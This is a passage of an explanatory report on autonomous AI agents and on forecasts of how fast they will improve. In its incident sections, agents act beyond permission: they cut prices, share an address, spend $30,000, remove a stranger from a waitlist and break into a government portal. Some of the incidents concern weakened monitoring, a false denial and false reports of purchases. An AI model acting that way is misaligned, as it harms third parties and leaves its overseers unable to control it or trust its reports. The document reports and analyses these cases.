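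Robb found out about the sale because Muse told him late that night, when he could no longer prevent the buyer's visit. It described the failed collection, acknowledged that the automatic reply had made matters worse, and said it had already apologised to the buyer from Robb's account. Muse didn't hide the sale from Robb, but the buyer received a false statement. The screenshots don't explain why Muse acted as it did.

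According to Infostart, Meta says Robb had authorised Muse to send messages in his name. Even if he had, permission to answer buyers doesn't clearly include permission to lower the price or give out a home address. Robb later told Muse not to agree to any collection without his explicit approval.

In a second Muse case, a Meta employee wrote in an internal post that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Reuters made the post public in November, in a report that The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. The report doesn't describe what the employee had asked for or how they discovered the booking, and it mentions no attempt by Muse to conceal it. Meta described the examples in the report as isolated incidents.

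A much larger sum was involved when Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, told an AI agent from Tasklet to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent obtained one for $30,000, which he could not afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping*, which retells the story from *The New York Times*, does not mention the agent concealing anything. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, said that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions.

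Heyneman had asked for a speaking slot, but he hadn't agreed to pay $30,000 for it. A human assistant would probably have asked him about the fee, because most people would assume that such a request doesn't include permission to spend that much. The owner of the bearing buyer could run into the same problem with an ordinary instruction like "keep us supplied".

The fourth case involved no money. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, wanted an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work as an agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. When he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether he could move higher, and the agent removed the stranger in first place (The Indian Express, 2026).

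Bird hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone. When he told it to undo the removal, it could not restore the stranger's place. Bird made the case public in a blog post, and the published account describes no attempt to hide the removal from him. The stranger was in a worse position to find out, because someone who drops off a waiting list may assume the class was full.

### Reports that can't be relied on

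In the keyboard sale, the owner's best source of information was the agent itself, but an agent's account isn't always reliable. Meta employees complained that Muse told users about transactions that never took place, The Straits Times reports. It also made up prices for products they did buy, which cost them money. Meta said that many of the strange messages its employees had reported were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made them up, and that it had already dealt with them.

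If the program reports a purchase that never happened, its owner can catch the error by checking the bank's records. But a false report makes the next true one easier to dismiss. If the program has already reported three orders of bearings that it never placed, its owner may ignore a fourth report about a real order, and the purchase would go unnoticed even though the program had reported it.

These four cases also give a one-sided picture of how agents behave. Each became public because someone who was annoyed, embarrassed or had lost money spoke about it. A $30,000 fee is hard to overlook, but a purchase that an agent successfully hid would not make the news. Systematic searches of an agent's logs provide better evidence because they don't depend on anyone complaining.

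### What the AI companies found in their logs

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. It reported finding three incidents in which models had entered the systems of real organisations without permission. The models had been working on cybersecurity exercises with an invented target. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected.

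The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

People could not have read 9.2 million records. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 years of full-time work. Five minutes would also be far too short to review the runs in the four incidents, which lasted 10 to 34 hours each. An agent's actions can therefore be completely logged without any person knowing about them.

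In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic concluded that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. The models had kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no other goals. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended. The models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and they took harmful actions to complete the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

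Anthropic examined its own models, so it had an interest in the result, and its check of the fourth incident was only preliminary. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic has already revised part of its account. In July it said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but in September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. The finding on concealment is more reliable because it rests mainly on what the models did, which the logs record.

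When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This gives some reason for caution because it shows that a model's account of its actions can depend on who it expects to read it, although that is not the same as concealing a purchase or a break-in.

In a clearer case, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two incidents (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, though the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence.

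A false denial misleads the owner whatever its cause. It is harder to establish whether the agent was trying to hide something, because language models also produce false statements by mistake, as Muse did about purchases. Investigators would need to know whether the agent's context window still contained a record of the action when the agent denied it. If so, a simple error is less likely, though still possible.

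The trials with businesses provide smaller examples. Mona, the agent that ran a café in Stockholm, sent emails in employees' names, and Claude Opus 4.6 lied to simulated customers and suppliers. Andon Labs could read everything both agents wrote. Agents can therefore deceive the people they deal with and still leave a full record for their owners. Automated monitoring helps owners find such behaviour, but it doesn't catch everything.

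### A break-in that went unnoticed for weeks

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test, and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. It broke in after the portal blocked some of its requests for information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

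OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

The documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show when each group found out about the break-in, which took place early on 19 June, Australian time.

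| Date in 2026 | Who knew | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 11 September | The cybersecurity team at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The public | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in only because it reviewed billions of earlier runs. It began the review after its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other services in July. Without those more conspicuous incidents, OpenAI might have started the review much later.

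Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the incident and its email to the government. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 am on 10 September to a public address for reporting security problems. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later, and the agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September.

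Neither report describes the agent trying to hide what it had done. OpenAI had the records of the run all along, and the email then sat unread in a government inbox. The delay came from the people and organisations around the agent, so we can learn very little from it about an agent's skill at deception. The bearings order could also go unnoticed if the confirmation arrived in a mailbox that nobody checked.

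The comparison has limits, because a break-in normally involves no payment. The agent took nothing that Services Australia would have missed, whereas a purchase reduces somebody's bank balance and leaves a supplier expecting payment. Accountants also check bank records regularly for other reasons. A purchase is therefore more likely to be noticed without a special investigation, at least if it is large relative to the owner's usual spending.

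### An agent without an owner

An agent with no owner would have nobody to report to, and its spending wouldn't appear on an owner's account statements. But it would have difficulty paying for anything. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent has no identity as a natural person, which makes ordinary banking hard to access. Legal systems also don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and usually hold its developers or operators liable instead.

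A bank must identify a customer before opening an account. It asks a person for details such as name, date of birth and address, and asks a company who owns and controls it. An agent can fill in the form, but it can't truthfully give these details about itself. Mona had a similar problem because it had no Swedish digital identity, but it had a company behind it that could sign.

The problem continues after the payment, because the storage company wants a tenant who owes the rent, and a supplier that receives a complaint wants to know who owns the bearings. If software can't own property or be a party to a contract, the tenant and the owner must each be a person or a company. PYMNTS's *Enterprise AI Gets Real as Davos 2026 Focuses on Agents* (2026) summarises a World Economic Forum article, which argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the human or organisation behind it.

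One of Anthropic's incidents shows how much lacking a way to pay can matter. During its long run on the real internet, Claude Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number and failed. The same model got into a security company's database. A person with a bank card probably couldn't have done that, but could have bought the number in a few minutes.

An agent that uses its owner's accounts avoids these difficulties. The supplier sees an existing customer, and the bank has already checked the cardholder's identity. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, told Kiplinger that after the first login retailers "can't help but think it's you doing these transactions".

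Some payment companies are starting to distinguish purchases made by agents from those made by their owners. American Express has announced a service that verifies the identity of certain agents when they make a purchase and protects eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, according to CBS News. With such a service, the bank would know that an agent had ordered the bearings, but not whether the owner had wanted them, unless the owner had recorded what the agent was allowed to buy.

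A program without an owner has to satisfy the identity checks of a bank and a storage company, while one with an owner can pass for that person at both, though the payment then appears on the owner's statement. A household would immediately notice a $2,000 charge for bearings, but in a factory that buys parts every week, the person who pays the invoices may not know who ordered what. Many firms therefore pay an invoice only if it matches an order that a named employee has approved. They introduced this rule because of human mistakes and fraud, long before any program could place an order.

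## How fast is the gap closing, and why do experts disagree?

A firm's invoice rule will still stop next year's agents, but many of the other obstacles to buying the bearings depend on how good the agents are, which changes every few months. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do any office job within about a year, while others expect AI to take decades to change how most institutions work.

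### Extending the trend

METR's latest time horizon is 27 hours, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. If the trend continues, agents will succeed at half of month-long tasks around September 2027, about nine and a half months from now.

High reliability takes longer. Under the half-life rule, today's agents reach 99% success only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. A 40-hour working week is about 100 times as long, so reaching 99% on a task of that length would take 6.7 doublings, or two years. The bearings would take a clerk about three hours, and agents would reach 99% on a task of that length in 11 months.

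These dates depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Assumptions | Months until 50% success on a working month | Months until 99% success on a three-hour purchase | Months until 99% success on a working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months, half-life rule | 9.5 | 11 | 24 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | 21 | 47 |
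| METR's curve with GPT-5's slope instead of the half-life rule | 9.5 | 18 | 32 |
| 2.5 hours now instead of 27 | 22 | 23 | 36 |
| 2.5 hours now and doubling every 7 months | 42 | 45 | 71 |

The main assumption is that the doubling continues at the same pace. A shortage of chips, electricity or money could slow it, perhaps to one doubling every seven months, METR's 2025 estimate of the long-run trend. AI that speeds up AI research could make it faster. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the times would be 3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. Their sum would approach 36 months but never reach it, so the time horizon would pass any given length in less than three years. No agent will have an infinite time horizon, but one that reliably found and fixed its own mistakes might handle tasks of almost any length.

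*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this disagreement over whether the trend will speed up a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons. Another is that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers.

The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work in question. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on that work is closer to 2.5 hours than to 27. Starting from 2.5 hours adds about a year to each date. Nobody has measured 99% reliability on long tasks, so the last two columns also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. For the bearings, the dates apply only if agents improve at buying as fast as they improve at programming.

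Even the most pessimistic row gives less than six years. Anyone who expects a much longer wait has to believe that progress will slow sharply or that these tests miss something essential.

### The case for a short gap

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would include buying bearings but not carrying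 them, will exist before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its AI. METR put the pace at about twice the historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so a year's worth of progress takes about seven months. Their figure matches 2^0.8 = 1.74, which counts the 80% share on a logarithmic scale. The ends of METR's range would give 1.2 and 2.4 by the same calculation.

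Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

The group checked the new forecast with several simpler calculations:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives July or September 2027.
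- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

These results agree, but that is weaker support than it seems because several of them draw on figures from inside a few AI companies. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its public report, so outsiders can't check it. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, some of that acceleration would stop when spending levelled off.

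The group has also moved its dates both later and earlier. In December 2025 it moved them later, and Kokotajlo spoke of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 his date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By then the group had also shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

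An exchange in the newsletter Second Thoughts refers to the group's earlier check of *AI 2027*, which found that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The group now estimates that the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's usefulness in research rose extraordinarily fast, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates shift the date a lot, and warns against any plan that works only if the forecast is right.

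### The case for a longer gap

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the floor plan and reorganised the work around them.

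Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect testing and regulation to keep adoption slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, however good the models become.

Their other main distinction is between capability and reliability. An agent may be able to order the right bearing once long before it can do so nearly every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues tested 14 models for qualities such as consistency when a task is repeated. They found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, though those models are now well out of date.

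The two camps agree on more than one would expect from their forecasts. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

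Events in 2026 have supported the expectation about mundane tasks. In one test, agents worked on office projects that would take several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources, as the bearing buyer must combine information about the storm, the prices and the yard. Shoppers' reluctance to let agents pay also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

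Individual use has grown faster than their comparison with electricity suggests. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. But this doesn't refute their point about institutions, because people can ask a chatbot for advice every day while factories stay organised as they were.

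They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 study in which AI raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers counts against this, although giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. The tasks come from the staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Each task has a list of requirements, and a model's score is the share it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

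In the October round, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's clean style.

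*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six models, and graders marked the work by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have solved the problem.

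Models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October round, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, models will keep failing the rest, even as they take over more of the work.

A model can also score well while completing almost no tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts (0.82²⁰). At 97% per requirement, it would succeed 54% of the time. An increase from 65% to 82% per requirement would therefore hardly change how many tasks Epoch could hand over, while the next 15 points would change it a lot. This helps explain why both camps can find encouragement in the same test.

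The 17-point difference needs explaining because GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single score can hide different strengths. Jaeho Lee split the index by field for the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Mowshowitz describes a similar imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

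Other tests of office work rank the two models differently. On Agents' Last Exam, which also gives credit for partly finished assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. These figures come from OpenAI, as reported in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. A factory choosing an agent to buy parts would learn more from testing both models on last year's orders than from these rankings.

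### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to messy ones?

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents that improve at tasks that software can check will also improve at tasks that need judgement. Developers can train a model on millions of programming tasks because a test immediately shows whether each program runs. No such test exists for whether a research plan is good or a purchase is sensible.

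The best evidence that the gains carry over comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rate doubled about every three months, similar to the growth in time horizons, though some of the increase came from better software around the models.

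One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes another messy assignment. The business professor Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople about parks and waterworks that towns were planning. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. This resembles inferring a bearing shortage from scattered signs, but good research doesn't show that anyone will pay for the newsletter.

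Naam replies that benchmark results and performance on real work are diverging. At an 80% success rate, the task length implied by benchmark trends is 33 times what OpenAI's internal records show and 41 times what Google's show. He finds that the task length in OpenAI's records grew much more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted.

If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 18 months, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. If the ratio keeps growing, the delay will grow too, and the benchmark trend will be of little use for predicting when a company can leave a job to an agent.

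OpenAI's records partly support both sides. In March, its agents succeeded on 23% of assignments of two to four hours. By October, they succeeded on 35% of assignments of four to eight hours, so the length of task they could manage at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time, which grew more slowly. The length of task that agents can complete occasionally may therefore be growing much faster than the length they can complete reliably, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

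### Does physical work follow software?

Robots still lag far behind software, but general models have begun to control them without special training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 beat most systems built to control robots, and its skill extended to tasks it had never trained on. If this progress continues, robots may not need the enormous collections of recorded movements they now lack.

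However, a simulated arm doesn't wear out, and dropping a simulated cup costs nothing. Companies still have to build real robots and test them in homes and factories, and better software can shorten only part of that work. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, took 11 years to reach the public.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work could be right even if robots improved slowly. The bearing buyer doesn't need robots either, because it can pay the storage company's staff. A system that had no human help would have to wait for better robots.

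### Is ability or permission the tighter limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model doesn't remove the need for a bank's consent, a regulator's approval or a manager's trust. The journalist Reed Albergotti takes a similar view of the pace in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, arguing that today's abilities alone could drive years of innovation and growth as companies keep finding uses for them.

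The AI Futures Project's best reply is that the most important step needs hardly any outside permission. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, because the company owns the computers and employs the people who check the results. If that produced much more capable AI, other companies would face competitive pressure to use it.

In the trials with small businesses, Luna and Mona had permission to act, along with money, accounts and a company's backing. They still lost money, partly through mistakes that a better manager would have avoided. Their owners had trusted them further than their abilities justified. Muse, by contrast, lacked permission at Amazon, which blocked it regardless of how well it could shop.

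Agents' abilities are currently changing much faster than the rules for using them. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, while a bill or a court case about shopping agents can easily take longer than a year. Permission is therefore likely to matter more as agents improve, unless owners and shops relax their checks at a similar pace. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to tighten those checks instead. They call for an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, and their forecast for 2027 assumes that no such slowdown happens.
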